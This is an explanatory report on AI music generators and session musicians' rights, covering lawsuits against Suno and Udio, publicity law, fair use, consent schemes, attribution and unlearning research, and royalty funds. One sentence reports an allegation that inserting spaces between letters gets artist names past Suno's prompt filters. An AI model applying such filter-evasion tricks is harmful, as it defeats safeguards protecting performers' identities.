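
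Bette Midler's case against the Ford Motor Company supports the blog's argument. Ford's advertising agency had a licence for a song she had recorded, but she declined to sing it in a commercial, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. In 1988 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Midler could sue. The imitation did not infringe the copyright in her recording, but the agency's licence for the song did not give it the right to sell cars with an imitation of her voice.

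The main counter-argument comes from a 2006 ruling by the same court. The singer Debra Laws had sued Sony over a Jennifer Lopez single that sampled Laws's recording "Very Special". The label Elektra controlled the recording and had licensed the sample. The court held that federal copyright law overrode Laws's publicity claim, because she was really objecting to the use of a copyrighted recording. Otherwise, a performer could use state law to veto any licence the copyright owner granted.

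AI training uses the recording itself under the owner's licence, as the Lopez sample did, but it can also lead to an imitation of a recognisable person, as in the Ford commercial. The Trichordist's claim is therefore strong for imitations, but doubtful when a licensed developer only trains on a recording and does not offer to imitate the performer.

The musicians Jason Isbell, David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle are trying to extend identity rights to the model itself. They sued Suno in Boston on 31 August 2026 without making a copyright claim. The suit will test the argument made on The Trichordist, but it is not independent support for that argument because Lowery founded the blog. In their complaint, Isbell, Lowery, Forsyth and colleagues (2026) allege that Suno paired recordings with musicians' names during training, so that typing a name now produces a song in that musician's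 style. They argue that a label's right to license a recording does not include the identities of the people on it.

Suno says it does not use artist names to label its training data and that its filters block them as prompts. The musicians say Suno accepted their names anyway. They also allege that putting spaces between the letters can get past the filters, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*. Suno could also argue that songs are artistic expression, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising.

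The musicians point out that Warner promised artists control over the use of their names and voices in Suno's songs. They also cite the principles of the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition, which call for separate permission to use performers' voices and likenesses. The RIAA, the labels' trade body, is a member. Both examples show that the industry accepts separate consent as good practice, but not that the law requires it for training.

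### The singer and the violinist

A singer with a recognisable voice can use these rights against a service that sells imitations of her. In Illinois she may also have some control over training, because a state privacy law requires companies to get written consent before collecting a "voiceprint", a set of measurements that can identify someone by voice. Isbell and colleagues allege that Suno created voiceprints when it processed recordings. If a court agrees, Suno may have broken that law before anyone generated a song.

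Calle's case is a useful test of whether instrumentalists can sue. According to the complaint, the saxophonist has played on more than 1,700 albums, including records by Frank Sinatra and Gloria Estefan. When someone entered only "Ed Calle" into Suno, it produced two Latin jazz songs with pictures of a saxophone and palm trees, and described one song as having "ad-lib sax stabs between lines". The musicians argue that even a session player known mainly to people who read album credits should be able to sue if Suno responds to that player's name.

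The example is limited evidence that Suno imitated Calle's playing, because Suno could have produced Latin jazz with a saxophone just by linking him to that genre and instrument. The use of his name is easier to prove than the use of his sound.

A violinist in an uncredited string section would gain almost nothing from an argument based on her identity. Users are unlikely to type her name, and listeners could not pick out her playing from the rest of the section. The musicians also say they do not claim to own any style. Suno could train on every record she played on without using her identity in a way a court would recognise, so she would need a contract or a new law.

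### Tennessee's law and the federal bill

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is the best-known state law on AI imitation of musicians. It extended the state's protection of names and likenesses to voices, both real and simulated. It also allows claims against anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to imitate someone without permission. Suno would presumably argue that its software's main purpose is to make new songs.

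The act defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual". A guitarist with a famous tone might argue that this includes his playing, but the rest of the definition refers to a person's actual or simulated voice, so a court would probably limit it to speech and singing. Neither reading would protect an anonymous violinist, because nobody can identify her from the sound.

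The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness, according to McDermott (2026) in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*. Online platforms would have to remove AI imitations that the person had not licensed. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. Some senators raised First Amendment concerns but expected to resolve them before a full Senate vote, Law360 reported in *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

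The bill was waiting for that vote in July (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). Like the other music bills, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by January.

The bill's sponsors want it to protect "voice and visual likeness", according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). That would help a singer whose voice someone clones, but not a violinist whose recordings help a model produce generic string parts. Both the Tennessee law and the federal bill mainly concern imitations of people. A developer that trained on a singer's records but prevented its model from imitating her would probably comply with both.

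### Whether developers need permission at all

Suno's main defence is that it did not need the labels' permission. In its answer to Universal and Sony, Suno (2026) described training as a "back-end technological process, invisible to the public", that leads to a "non-infringing new product". The claim that the product is non-infringing relies on the sound-alike rule. If the new songs infringe nobody's recording, Suno can argue that it copied the old ones for a legitimate purpose.

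Judges deciding fair use weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the original's market. They ask in particular whether the new use is "transformative", meaning it serves a different purpose from the original.

AI companies won two important rulings on books in 2025. In a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found training on books highly transformative and ruled it fair use. In a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but mainly because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought competition from large numbers of AI-generated works could defeat a fair use defence in other cases.

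Universal and Sony similarly argue that Suno's songs compete for the same listeners and streaming revenue as the recordings it copied. Alsup, by contrast, saw no sign that Anthropic's model was giving users copies of the authors' books. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the labels cite Deezer's finding that AI tracks made up more than half of new uploads in July 2026. But uploads are a poor measure of competition, and Deezer found that AI tracks made up a much smaller share of streams, which helps Suno.

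According to *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026), the labels also say that Suno's deals with Warner, BMG and Believe prove that a market for training licences exists. On this argument, Suno deprived the labels of fees by training without a licence. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this kind of argument when authors made it, partly because it is circular. A copyright owner loses a fee only if the law required the developer to pay one. The music deals make the argument more concrete, but it is still circular, since Warner's deal came out of a lawsuit settlement.

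The judge in music publishers' recent case against Anthropic over song lyrics has not yet clearly favored either side. She seemed open to finding fair use at an October hearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

### The cases against Udio and Suno

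The labels now have two lawsuits against Udio and two against Suno, because judges refused to let the labels add tens of thousands of recordings to the original suits.

| Lawsuit | Recordings | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Sony v. Udio, New York, June 2024 | 333 | Udio must provide a sample of its logs by 18 December 2026 |
| Sony v. Udio, New York, July 2026 | Thousands | Sony filed it after failing to expand the first case |
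| Universal and Sony v. Suno, Boston, June 2024 | 560 | Motions that could decide fair use are due by 22 June 2027 |
| Universal and Sony v. Suno, Boston, September 2026 | 60,202 | Suno asked on 30 October to pause the case |

Judge Jeannette Vargas set Udio's deadline on 1 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). The logs record what users typed and what Udio generated. They could show how often people asked for something close to an existing artist or recording, which would matter to the argument about competition. Sony and Udio have hired a neutral statistician to help them choose a fair sample.

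In Boston, the labels used audio fingerprinting to find their recordings in Suno's training data. They tried to add 61,026 of these recordings to the first case and said they were "only a small fraction" of the matches, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. Saylor refused on 18 August because he wanted to decide fair use without further delay, and he suggested a separate lawsuit. The labels filed one a month later.

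Suno could owe about $9 billion in the second case, compared with $84 million in the first, at the maximum of $150,000 per recording. Suno says that any infringement was innocent, which could reduce the damages to $200 per recording, or about $12 million for all 60,202. This wide range gives both sides good reason to settle before a jury sets the damages. Suno wants the second case to wait for the fair use ruling in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

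The September suit also covers v6, Suno's licensed model. Schwarzkopp reported that Universal and Sony call the model "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". They allege that Suno used knowledge distillation, in which developers train a new model to reproduce what an older one learned. They rely partly on a podcast interview in which Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said v6 drew on earlier versions' outputs and user data.

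The sound-alike rule could weaken the labels' case. If the older models' songs contain none of the labels' recorded sound, training v6 on those songs does not directly copy the labels' recordings. The labels would have to persuade the court that the original infringement carries over into the new model. If they fail, a developer could train one model without permission, use its output to train another and sell the second model without a licence.

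The labels have another claim that could survive even if they lose on fair use. They accuse Suno of "stream ripping", or bypassing YouTube's technical protections to download audio. Suno admits using a downloading tool called YT-DLP but argues that the law forbids breaking controls on access, not controls on copying, and that anyone can watch YouTube. Saylor allowed the claim to proceed in August, saying he needed more evidence about how the tools work. Sony's similar claim against Udio survived a motion to dismiss in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026).

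If the labels win on stream ripping, they could collect a great deal of money for past copying without forcing future developers to buy licences. In Anthropic's case, Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that this did not excuse the company for downloading pirated copies, and Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. A developer that obtained its recordings lawfully might avoid such a payment.

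### A different answer in Munich

On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court largely upheld a claim against Suno by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers. The case concerned six compositions but not the recordings of them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The compositions included "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5".

The court found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying the songs for training in the United States, storing them in its model, offering that model to the public and reproducing the songs in its output. The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which still contains a song even though it discards some of the data. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that they also applied US law to the American training and rejected fair use after 30 pages of analysis.

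Suno must stop the infringing uses and disclose related profits. The judgment was not final when issued, and the court had not yet decided damages, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026).

The Munich ruling does not bind American judges, who may reach a different result under US fair use law. GEMA also had an easier case about Suno's output than a US record label would have. Copyright in a composition covers the melody and words, so a new recording can infringe it without reusing any recorded sound. Because GEMA represents songwriters and publishers, session players get no share of any damages from its victory.

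### What a fair use ruling would do to the licences

A training licence is valuable to a developer mainly because it prevents the label from suing. If American courts decide that training is fair use, developers will have much less reason to buy one, and the AFM will be bargaining for a share of a smaller sum.

The labels would still have something to sell. Services that remix existing recordings reuse the actual sounds, so the sound-alike rule does not protect them. Developers may also pay for artists' names and voices, for high-quality files or to settle claims over how they obtained their data. In a hypothetical example, a developer pays a label $6 million a year for training and $4 million for remixes, and musicians receive 5 per cent of both. If the training fee disappeared, the musicians' share would fall from $500,000 to $200,000.

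The loss would be worst for players on less famous records. A developer may want millions of recordings for training, including obscure ones, whereas fans mostly want to remix songs they know.

A fair use ruling would also weaken any right to refuse that the AFM wins in its contract. A label that promised not to license a recording without the players' agreement would still be bound by that promise, but a developer with its own lawful copy could train on the recording without the label's permission. The union therefore needs the labels to beat Suno and Udio in court, even though it is suing two of those labels over the proceeds.

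If the labels win, their permission will become more valuable, but copyright law will still not require them to ask session players or share the money with them. Fair use motions in the Suno case are not due until June 2027, and appeals are likely to follow, so both sides would have to set the AI terms of any SRLA signed before then without knowing whether developers need the labels' permission.

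## How consent and credit could work in practice

Copyright law does not require a label to ask session players before it licenses their recordings, but a new SRLA could. The label and the union would then have to find the players, get their answers and act on them. In an invented example, a soul singer recorded a single in 1976 with twelve session musicians: a drummer, a bassist, a guitarist, a pianist and eight string players. Fifty years later, the label wants to include the recording in a licence for an AI music generator.

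### From the archive to the model

| Stage | Whom the companies could ask or name | How they could remove the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Label chooses recordings for the licence | The twelve players, their heirs or the union | Leave it off the list |
| Developer receives the audio files | Nobody new, because the file identifies the track but not the players | Delete it, along with copies on compilations and remasters |
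| Developer cuts the audio into clips and trains on them | The same players, if it has kept each clip linked to its track | Stop and start again without those clips |
| Developer releases the model | Everyone on a published list of training recordings | Retrain the model, or try to make it forget |
| User generates a song | Players on recordings that influenced the song, if anyone can identify them | Too late for that song |

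Consent matters most at the first stage, when the label can honour a refusal by leaving the recording off the training list. After training, the model contains no separate file of that recording to delete, because each of its internal numbers reflects many recordings.

If the label still has the multitrack tape, it could sometimes remove one player and keep the rest, for example by muting the bass before sending the song to the developer. That would not work for one violinist among eight who shared the same microphones. For most old recordings, the label has to include all twelve players or none.

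### Who has to agree

Suppose each of the twelve has an 80 per cent chance of being willing, regardless of what the others think. The label's chance of licensing the track depends heavily on the rule.

| Rule | If the label can reach all twelve | If it cannot find two of them |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in: all must agree | 7% | 0% |
| Opt-out: any player can block it, and all who object do so | 7% | 11% |
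| Opt-out: only half of those who object do so | 28% | 35% |
| Majority: at least seven must agree | 98% | 88% |
| Union decides for everyone | Depends on the union | Depends on the union |

Opt-in and opt-out rules both let any player block a licence, but a player who doesn't respond blocks it only under opt-in. An opt-out rule therefore gives players little control unless the label tells them about the licence and gives them time to object.

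A majority vote prevents one player from blocking a license, but it can be unfair to the minority. The eight string players could outvote the bassist, even if his line is the part listeners remember. Union consent is simplest for the label and covers players nobody can find, but it overrides members who object.

A veto has a larger effect across a catalogue, because the same musicians play on many recordings. If the label owned 10,000 recordings like this one, a strict opt-in rule would leave it with about 690 to license on average. A bassist who had played on 300 of the 10,000 could keep all 300 from being licensed, even if everyone else on them wanted to take part.

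Many players on older recordings have died, and a label seeking consent may have to find several heirs who disagree. Some living players are also hard to trace. SAG-AFTRA reported that a royalty fund for session performers paid out $60 million in 2019 but lacked enough information to pay some of the people it owed. Players asked only for consent would have less reason to come forward than those who were owed money.

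For new recordings, the label could ask each player for AI consent at the session and record the answer on the paperwork. Players who refuse might not get hired again, so the SRLA's ban on pressuring musicians into waivers would also have to cover AI consent. For the archive, the most workable of these rules seems to be union consent, with a right for individuals to object before the label sends any files.

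### Finding the twelve names

The label would start with the B-4 session report, which lists who played, the total number of musicians and the tracks' timings. The AFM's *SRLA Musician Packet* (2026) calls the track titles on the form "crucial" for working out who may be owed money later, but asks for them only "to the best of your ability". A song may also get a new title before its release.

The form describes a session, which may have produced several tracks. If the pianist sat out one of them, the leader should note that in a memo field. If the leader forgot in 1976, the label could credit the pianist on a track he didn't play on.

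The American Federation of Musicians tells employers to send copies of the B-4 form to the payroll company, the local union branch and the musicians' pension fund, and to keep one themselves. If the label has lost its copy, another may therefore survive elsewhere. But a non-union session would normally have no B-4.

The label must then match the session to the right audio file. Digital recordings usually carry an International Standard Recording Code (ISRC), which distinguishes one recording of a song from another. The code does not list the musicians, so the label has to link it to the B-4.

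*Follow or Surpass?* (2026) tried to make similar links for jazz trumpet players. The session details were fairly easy to find, but the matching audio was much harder. Labels had spread single sessions across several releases, and two companies had used the same album title for different compilations. Searching a streaming service by song title rarely found the right version, since Chet Baker, for example, recorded "I Fall in Love Too Easily" several times. Finding the exact recording meant looking up the album by its label code, then using the ISRC. A label knows its own catalogue better than outside researchers do, but it would have to do this for thousands of sessions, and pop records often have less detailed histories than jazz.

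### Taking a recording back out

Suppose the guitarist changes her mind after the developer has released the model. To remove her playing, the developer would have to delete every copy of the recording, train a new model on what remains and withdraw the old one. Developers sometimes start again, as Suno says it did for v6, but none would do so every time a musician asked. A contract could instead require the developer to leave out withdrawn recordings whenever it trains a new version. The guitarist's playing would stay in the current model until then. It could also influence the next model if the developer trained that model on the current one's output.

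Even full retraining may not change what users hear. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining an image generator from scratch without a random 40 per cent of its training pictures. Given the same random starting point, the new model produced images very similar to the old one's. If music models behave the same way, the guitarist's withdrawal would respect her wishes but would not stop the generator from competing with her.

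Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative, in which the developer adjusts a finished model to remove the influence of chosen training data. *No Encore* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions on the smallest model in MusicGen, a family of text-to-music systems, using about 500 pieces from its training data. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse so that the model becomes worse at those pieces. Random labelling retrains the model to connect the pieces' text descriptions with unrelated music.

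They then used a score called Fréchet audio distance to measure how far the model's output was from real music. A higher score means less realistic sound. Successful unlearning should raise the score for the chosen pieces and leave it unchanged for other music.

| Model | Chosen pieces | Other music |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.33 | 4.91 |
| After gradient ascent | 3.87 | 9.46 |
| After random labelling | 3.88 | 9.93 |

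The score rose by about 16 per cent for the music the model was supposed to forget and roughly doubled for other music. The output was also still broadly the same type of music as the chosen pieces. These are preliminary results on a small model, and the other music came from a collection it had never trained on, which may have exaggerated the damage. Still, no developer would accept that much damage for so little forgetting.

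A musician would also struggle to check whether unlearning had worked. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined image models that developers had adjusted to remove certain objects or artistic styles. Ordinary prompts no longer seemed to produce them, but the researchers could still recover them from inside the models. Their own unlearning method resisted such recovery much better than earlier ones, though they tested it only on images. A contract that relied on unlearning would need to let an independent expert inspect the model, because listening to the songs it generates would not be enough.

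### Two kinds of credit

Elsila describes credit as musicians being "named and credited". This could mean that the developer publishes the names of everyone whose recordings it trained on, or that it names the people who influenced a particular generated song.

The first is mainly clerical work. A licence for 5,000 recordings with twelve session players each would produce 60,000 credits, though many names would repeat. The label could compile them by matching its list of licensed recordings to the B-4s, without knowing how the model works. The list would stay the same however many songs users made. The union could start from the notice that the AFM says the present contract already requires.

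Naming the influences on one song requires training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training recording contributed to a model's output. In principle, a developer could measure this by training the model twice, once with a recording and once without it:

*influence of a recording = model's error on the song without the recording − its error on the song with it*

The error measures how badly the model predicts the song. If the error rises a lot when the developer leaves the 1976 single out of training, the single had a large influence. But to test every recording this way, the developer would have to train a new model for each one, so researchers use shortcuts.

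**Influence-based methods** score each training clip by how training on it adjusts the model. A researcher calculates how the model's internal numbers would have to change to fit the clip slightly better, then does the same for the generated song. If the two sets of changes point in the same direction, training on the clip pushed the model towards the song, and the clip gets a high score. In the simplest version, the researcher multiplies each change for the clip by the matching change for the song and adds up the results to get the score.

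**Unlearning-based methods** work backwards from the song. The researcher makes the model forget the song it has just generated, then measures how much worse it has become at each training recording:

*estimated influence = error on the recording after forgetting the song − error before*

The recordings on which the model's performance drops most get the most credit. The researcher has to change the model only once per song, instead of once for every recording.

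**Similarity-based methods** do not need access to the generator. A separate program turns the song and each training recording into a list of numbers describing its sound, then ranks the recordings by how close their numbers are to the song's. These methods are much easier for an outsider such as the AFM to use, but they measure resemblance, and a song can resemble a recording the generator never trained on.

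### What the experiments found

In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025), Choi, Koo and colleagues at Sony AI tested an unlearning-based method for attributing a model's output to its training tracks. Sony AI belongs to the same group as the record company bargaining with the AFM. The researchers used a text-to-music model they had trained on 115,000 tracks. To check the method against a known answer, they first made the model forget one of 40 training tracks at a time and looked for the track this affected most. The forgotten track always ranked first with the best settings, but it ranked about 6,600th on average with a setting that treated the silence added to short tracks as music.

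They then generated 16 songs and compared the method's scores with those of other methods. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the correlation was 0.46 with one common similarity method and 0.32 with another. They didn't know the correct answer for these songs, so they could not tell which method was right. Two methods could therefore credit different musicians for the same song, with no obvious way to settle the disagreement.

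Scoring the training tracks for each generated song took about five hours on eight high-end processors. Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the genAI blender* (2026) put the cost at about $250 per song. At that price, a service that produced 10,000 songs a day would spend $2.5 million a day on attribution, and a larger training set would cost more. The site also corrected press reports that the method could describe a song as, for example, 30 per cent Beatles and 10 per cent Queen. The method scores individual tracks, and someone would still have to convert those scores into shares for artists.

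Some influence-based methods tend to credit the same recordings whatever the user generates. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) tested four of them on a three-stage music generator. In the worst case, the scores for different outputs had an average correlation of 0.997, so the recordings received nearly the same relative scores each time. A label that used this method for credits might list the same names for a drum loop and a string quartet.

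In a later study, *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), Han, Liu and colleagues measured how much of each score was specific to one output. They trained four existing models further on 30,000 ten-second clips and generated 480 pieces with each. Influence common to all the pieces accounted for between 1 and 65 per cent of the variation in the scores, depending on the model and method, compared with about 0.2 per cent expected by chance.

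The scores did contain information. Models retrained without the 3,000 highest-scoring clips were worse at predicting the relevant pieces than models retrained without 3,000 random clips. But the experiment tested large batches of clips, so it is not evidence about any single recording.

The researchers also separated the influence shared by groups of similar outputs from the influence on one piece. When they grouped the outputs differently, about half of the 50 most influential clips changed under three of the methods, and 20 to 36 per cent under the others. A musician could therefore gain or lose a credit because whoever ran the calculation chose a different grouping.

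Similarity-based methods did only moderately well in a test where the correct matches were known. In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) further trained copies of three music generators on small sets of clips. They then mixed those clips with 228,000 others and checked how many appeared in the top ten matches for each generated piece.

| What the known clips had in common | Share found in the top ten |
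|---|---|
| Type of instrument | 47% |
| Named artist | 31% |
| Melody | 24% |
| Genre | 10% |

A commercial service would be harder to trace. Yu and Liu gave each copy at most six clips just before testing it, while a company like Suno trains on millions of recordings. In a version of the method they trained for this task, even going from three clips to six lowered the figure for named artists from 35 to 21 per cent.

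### Could a method credit the bassist?

None of these experiments identified one player within a full recording. Yu and Liu tested "instrument" with clips in which one kind of instrument, such as an acoustic guitar, was clearly dominant, and their "musician" was the named artist on a track. The influence-based and unlearning-based methods scored clips or whole tracks. If the 1976 single got a high score, the label could use the B-4 to name all twelve players, but it could not tell whether the model had learned more from the bass or from the strings.

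Keeping a record of what goes into each song is more promising. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, by a different team (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), presents MixAudio, a generator that takes recordings instead of text as its instructions. It creates each stem, or separate instrumental part, from a reference recording and logs which one it used. A user might choose the bass part from the 1976 single as the reference for a new bass line. The log would identify the recording, and the B-4 would identify the bassist.

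The team also tested whether the references affected the result. When they replaced one, the new part's similarity in tone to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, while its similarity to the original fell from 0.92 to 0.64. Most of the researchers work for Neutune, the company behind MixAudio, so an outside test would be useful. If the eight string players shared one stem, the method would credit them only as a group.

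Such a log covers only the recordings a user chooses. MixAudio, like other generators, also learned from a training set of recordings, whose players would get no credit for a particular song. The team checked separately for copied training music and found few cases. They considered influence estimates too unreliable to base royalties on but saw value in disclosing which works a developer had trained on. That supports using a log to credit players for individual songs and a full list of names to credit those in the training set.

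Udio could do something similar with Starstruck, since users of the planned app start from an existing song. The label could then look up the session players as well as the featured artist. Consent would also be easier to withdraw, because Udio could remove a recording from the app's selection without retraining its model.

### Attribution systems on the market

Music companies are adopting attribution tools despite these problems. In September 2025, STIM, a Swedish rights society, chose the start-up Sureel as its preferred provider for what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music. Warner bought Sureel in June 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI* (2026).

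In July 2026, the distributor Symphonic began offering its artists Sureel's tracking on an opt-in basis, Stassen reported in *WMG's Sureel teams up with Symphonic*. That month, the music publishers' group IMPEL started a trial in which independent publishers can test whether Sureel's tools help divide money fairly, according to Interspace Music's *IMPEL and Sureel AI Launch AI Attribution Sandbox* (2026).

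Warner's purchase could matter in the SRLA talks because, if the new contract tied credit to attribution scores, a company negotiating with the AFM would own one of the tools for producing them. The AFM could ask for an independent test before agreeing to such a contract. Yu and Liu's design would suit this test. The testers would train a model on recordings by known session players, generate some songs and check whether the tool named the right people.

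## What musicians could lose and how licence money could be shared

AI music could cost session players money in two ways. If listeners play AI tracks instead of records, less royalty money reaches the funds that pay players. If producers generate parts with AI instead of hiring people, players lose the session fee. The AFM cites streaming figures in its lawsuit, but a lost session costs a player far more than lost streams do.

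### AI tracks on Deezer

Deezer scans uploads for traces that AI generators leave in the sound. The number of fully AI-generated tracks it receives rose from 10,000 a day to about 75,000 in little more than a year, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). By October 2026 it was nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, which Wendel (2026) wrote for Deezer.

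AI tracks account for 1–3 per cent of Deezer's streams, and fraudsters generate many of those streams by playing their own uploads to collect royalties. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) put the fraudulent share of AI tracks' streams at up to 85 per cent in 2025, compared with 8 per cent for the whole catalogue. Deezer pays nothing for streams it identifies as fraudulent. At the 85 per cent rate, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up 0.15–0.45 per cent of all streams, so a musician who would otherwise earn $1,000 in royalties would lose less than $5.

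Musicians could lose more on services other than Deezer, which keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists and said in July that it would delete those used for fraud or not played for six months. The Star noted that AI-generated bands have drawn millions of streams on Spotify without listeners being told how the music was made. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, which gives it a commercial reason to stress how many AI tracks it finds.

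A widely quoted forecast is much gloomier. CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other authors, commissioned a study from the consultancy PMP Strategy, and Deezer took part. The study concluded that nearly 25 per cent of creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, could be at risk by 2028. Wendel repeats the figures without explaining how the consultants reached them. CISAC's members would benefit from stronger rules on AI, and revenue "at risk" is not the same as a predicted loss. The forecast is also a poor guide to session work, because session players earn mostly from fees and songwriters mostly from royalties.

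### Lost sessions

Under the 2017–2020 edition of the SRLA, labels owe the musicians' funds 0.36 per cent of their worldwide income from on-demand streaming, within limits tied to their US income. The parties may have changed the rate since. At that rate, a label that lost $1 million in streaming income to AI tracks would pay the funds $3,600 less. That is about the cost of hiring six players for a three-hour session, at $587.09 each in wages and benefits. If a producer generated a string part instead of hiring eight violinists for one such session, musicians would immediately lose more, about $4,700.

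Deezer's figures do not capture this kind of loss because they count only fully AI-generated music. A song with a human singer and AI-generated strings would not be included. If it became a hit, it might add to the human share of streams even though the string players had lost their work.

Producers will find it easier to replace players if listeners don't notice. Deezer commissioned the polling company Ipsos to test 9,000 people in eight countries in November 2025, and 97 per cent could not tell two AI songs from one human-made song. A 3 per cent success rate is worse than chance, because people guessing at random would label all three songs correctly about one time in eight. The AI songs may have sounded more human than people expected, or Ipsos may have scored the answers in an unusual way. The participants were judging finished songs, whereas a producer choosing between a real bassist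 and a generated bass line also cares whether the player can respond to the singer or suggest something better.

Library music, which film and video makers license for background use, is probably more exposed to AI than major-label records. The buyer often wants a certain mood and length rather than a particular performer, and the same is true of much advertising music. The SRLA covers neither kind of session, so even a generous AI clause in the new contract would not compensate musicians who lost that work.

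The SRLA might slightly reduce the savings on records. Its definition of a musician includes people who make a computer produce music. The AFM could therefore argue that a producer who types a prompt for a string part is owed a session fee, though that would be one fee instead of eight.

The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives no count of lost sessions. The union does not need a count to prove a breach of contract, but one would help in the talks. The data may already exist, because employers report each musician's union-scale wages to the pension funds. If those wages fell while the labels released as many records as before, that would be much better evidence of displacement than the number of tracks on Deezer. It would still not prove that AI was the cause, since producers were replacing players with synthesizers and samples long before Suno.

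### What players earn after the session now

Session players already receive some money from later uses of recordings. The table lists the main sources, using the 2017–2020 terms where the AFM's current guide has no figure.

| Use of the recording | Payment | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand streaming | 0.36% of the label's worldwide receipts, within limits | Pension fund first, then two other funds |
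| Online and satellite radio | 5% of royalties set under US law | Session musicians and backing singers |
| Sampling in a new song | $400 for the first sample, or 2% of all the label's revenue from the sampling licence if that revenue exceeds $25,000 | Players on the sampled recording, in equal shares |
| Video game, flat fee under $30,000 | 3% of the fee | Pension fund (2%) and Music Performance Trust Fund (1%) |
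| Video game, flat fee of $30,000 or more | $198 each, plus pension and any extras | Players without a royalty deal |
| Video game, royalties under $30,000 in the first five quarters | 3.25% of the income | Pension fund (2.25%) and Music Performance Trust Fund (1%) |

The 2017 contract was the first to require labels to share on-demand streaming income with the Sound Recording Special Payments Fund and the Music Performance Trust Fund, according to the American Federation of Musicians (2017). Before then, the union had placed its hopes in downloads. In *Cracking the Digital Code*, an article from the early years of smartphones, its New York branch, Local 802, suggested that better marketing of digital albums "could really shore up the fund", but listeners moved to streaming. An AI clause that named today's products could become outdated in the same way, so the union would be safer with a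 share of all AI income.

Under the 2017–2020 terms, the major labels first pay the pension fund a fixed combined sum, which reached $6 million a year in 2019. If a label's 0.36 per cent exceeds its share of that sum, two-thirds of the excess goes to the Special Payments Fund and one-third to the Music Performance Trust Fund. A small fall in streaming income would therefore reduce payments to those two funds before it reduced payments to the pension fund.

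The **Special Payments Fund** pays musicians each August according to their recent SRLA wages, whether or not anyone played their records that year. *Main Annual Distribution*, a guide to the fund's payments, explains the method. The fund counts all of a musician's wages from the previous year, 80 per cent of those from the year before, then 60, 40 and 20 per cent. It adds these up and divides the money in proportion:

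*player's payment = money available × player's weighted wages ÷ all players' weighted wages*

In the guide's example, a musician earned $1,000 in each of the five years, which gives weighted wages of $3,000. The weighted wages of all musicians total $30 million. If the fund had $8 million to distribute, this musician would receive $800. A bassist who retired six years ago would receive nothing, even if millions of people still streamed his records.

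**Radio royalties** are linked more closely to the recording. When an online or satellite station plays a record under the licence that US law provides, the rights owner gets 50 per cent of the royalty, the featured artist gets 45 per cent, and a fund for the other performers gets 5 per cent, according to SoundExchange's *Digital performance royalties*. SoundExchange distributed $494.7 million in the first half of 2025 (SoundExchange, 2025). If all of it was split this way, about $25 million went to the fund.

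The AFM and SAG-AFTRA set up the fund, which shares these royalties equally between session musicians and backing singers, according to Music Connection's *The Ongoing Struggle to Collect and Provide Royalties to Performers*. It has paid more than $650 million to union and non-union performers, according to *Music Notes*. That includes a record payment of over $70 million in April 2021, according to BroadwayWorld (2021). The law separates this 5 per cent before labels are paid, so they cannot keep it. The rule does not apply to AI licences, because labels negotiate those privately.

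Britain has a fund for session players on older recordings, which make up much of what a label can license for AI training. When lawmakers extended copyright in recordings, they required record companies to pay extra to session players whose records still earned money, as PPL's *What is copyright term extension?* explains. PPL, which collects recording royalties in Britain, distributes the money. PPL (2025) announced a payment of £2.3 million to more than 20,000 performers, an average of less than £115 each.

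The video game terms show how much the method of payment matters. A label that licensed a record with eight session players for $29,000 would pay the funds $870, and the players would get nothing directly. At $30,000, it would owe the eight players $1,584 plus pension contributions, or just over 5 per cent of the fee. At $300,000, it would owe them the same $1,584, or about half a per cent. Players do well from a fixed payment when the fee is low or the group is large, but a percentage is better for them when a licence is very valuable.

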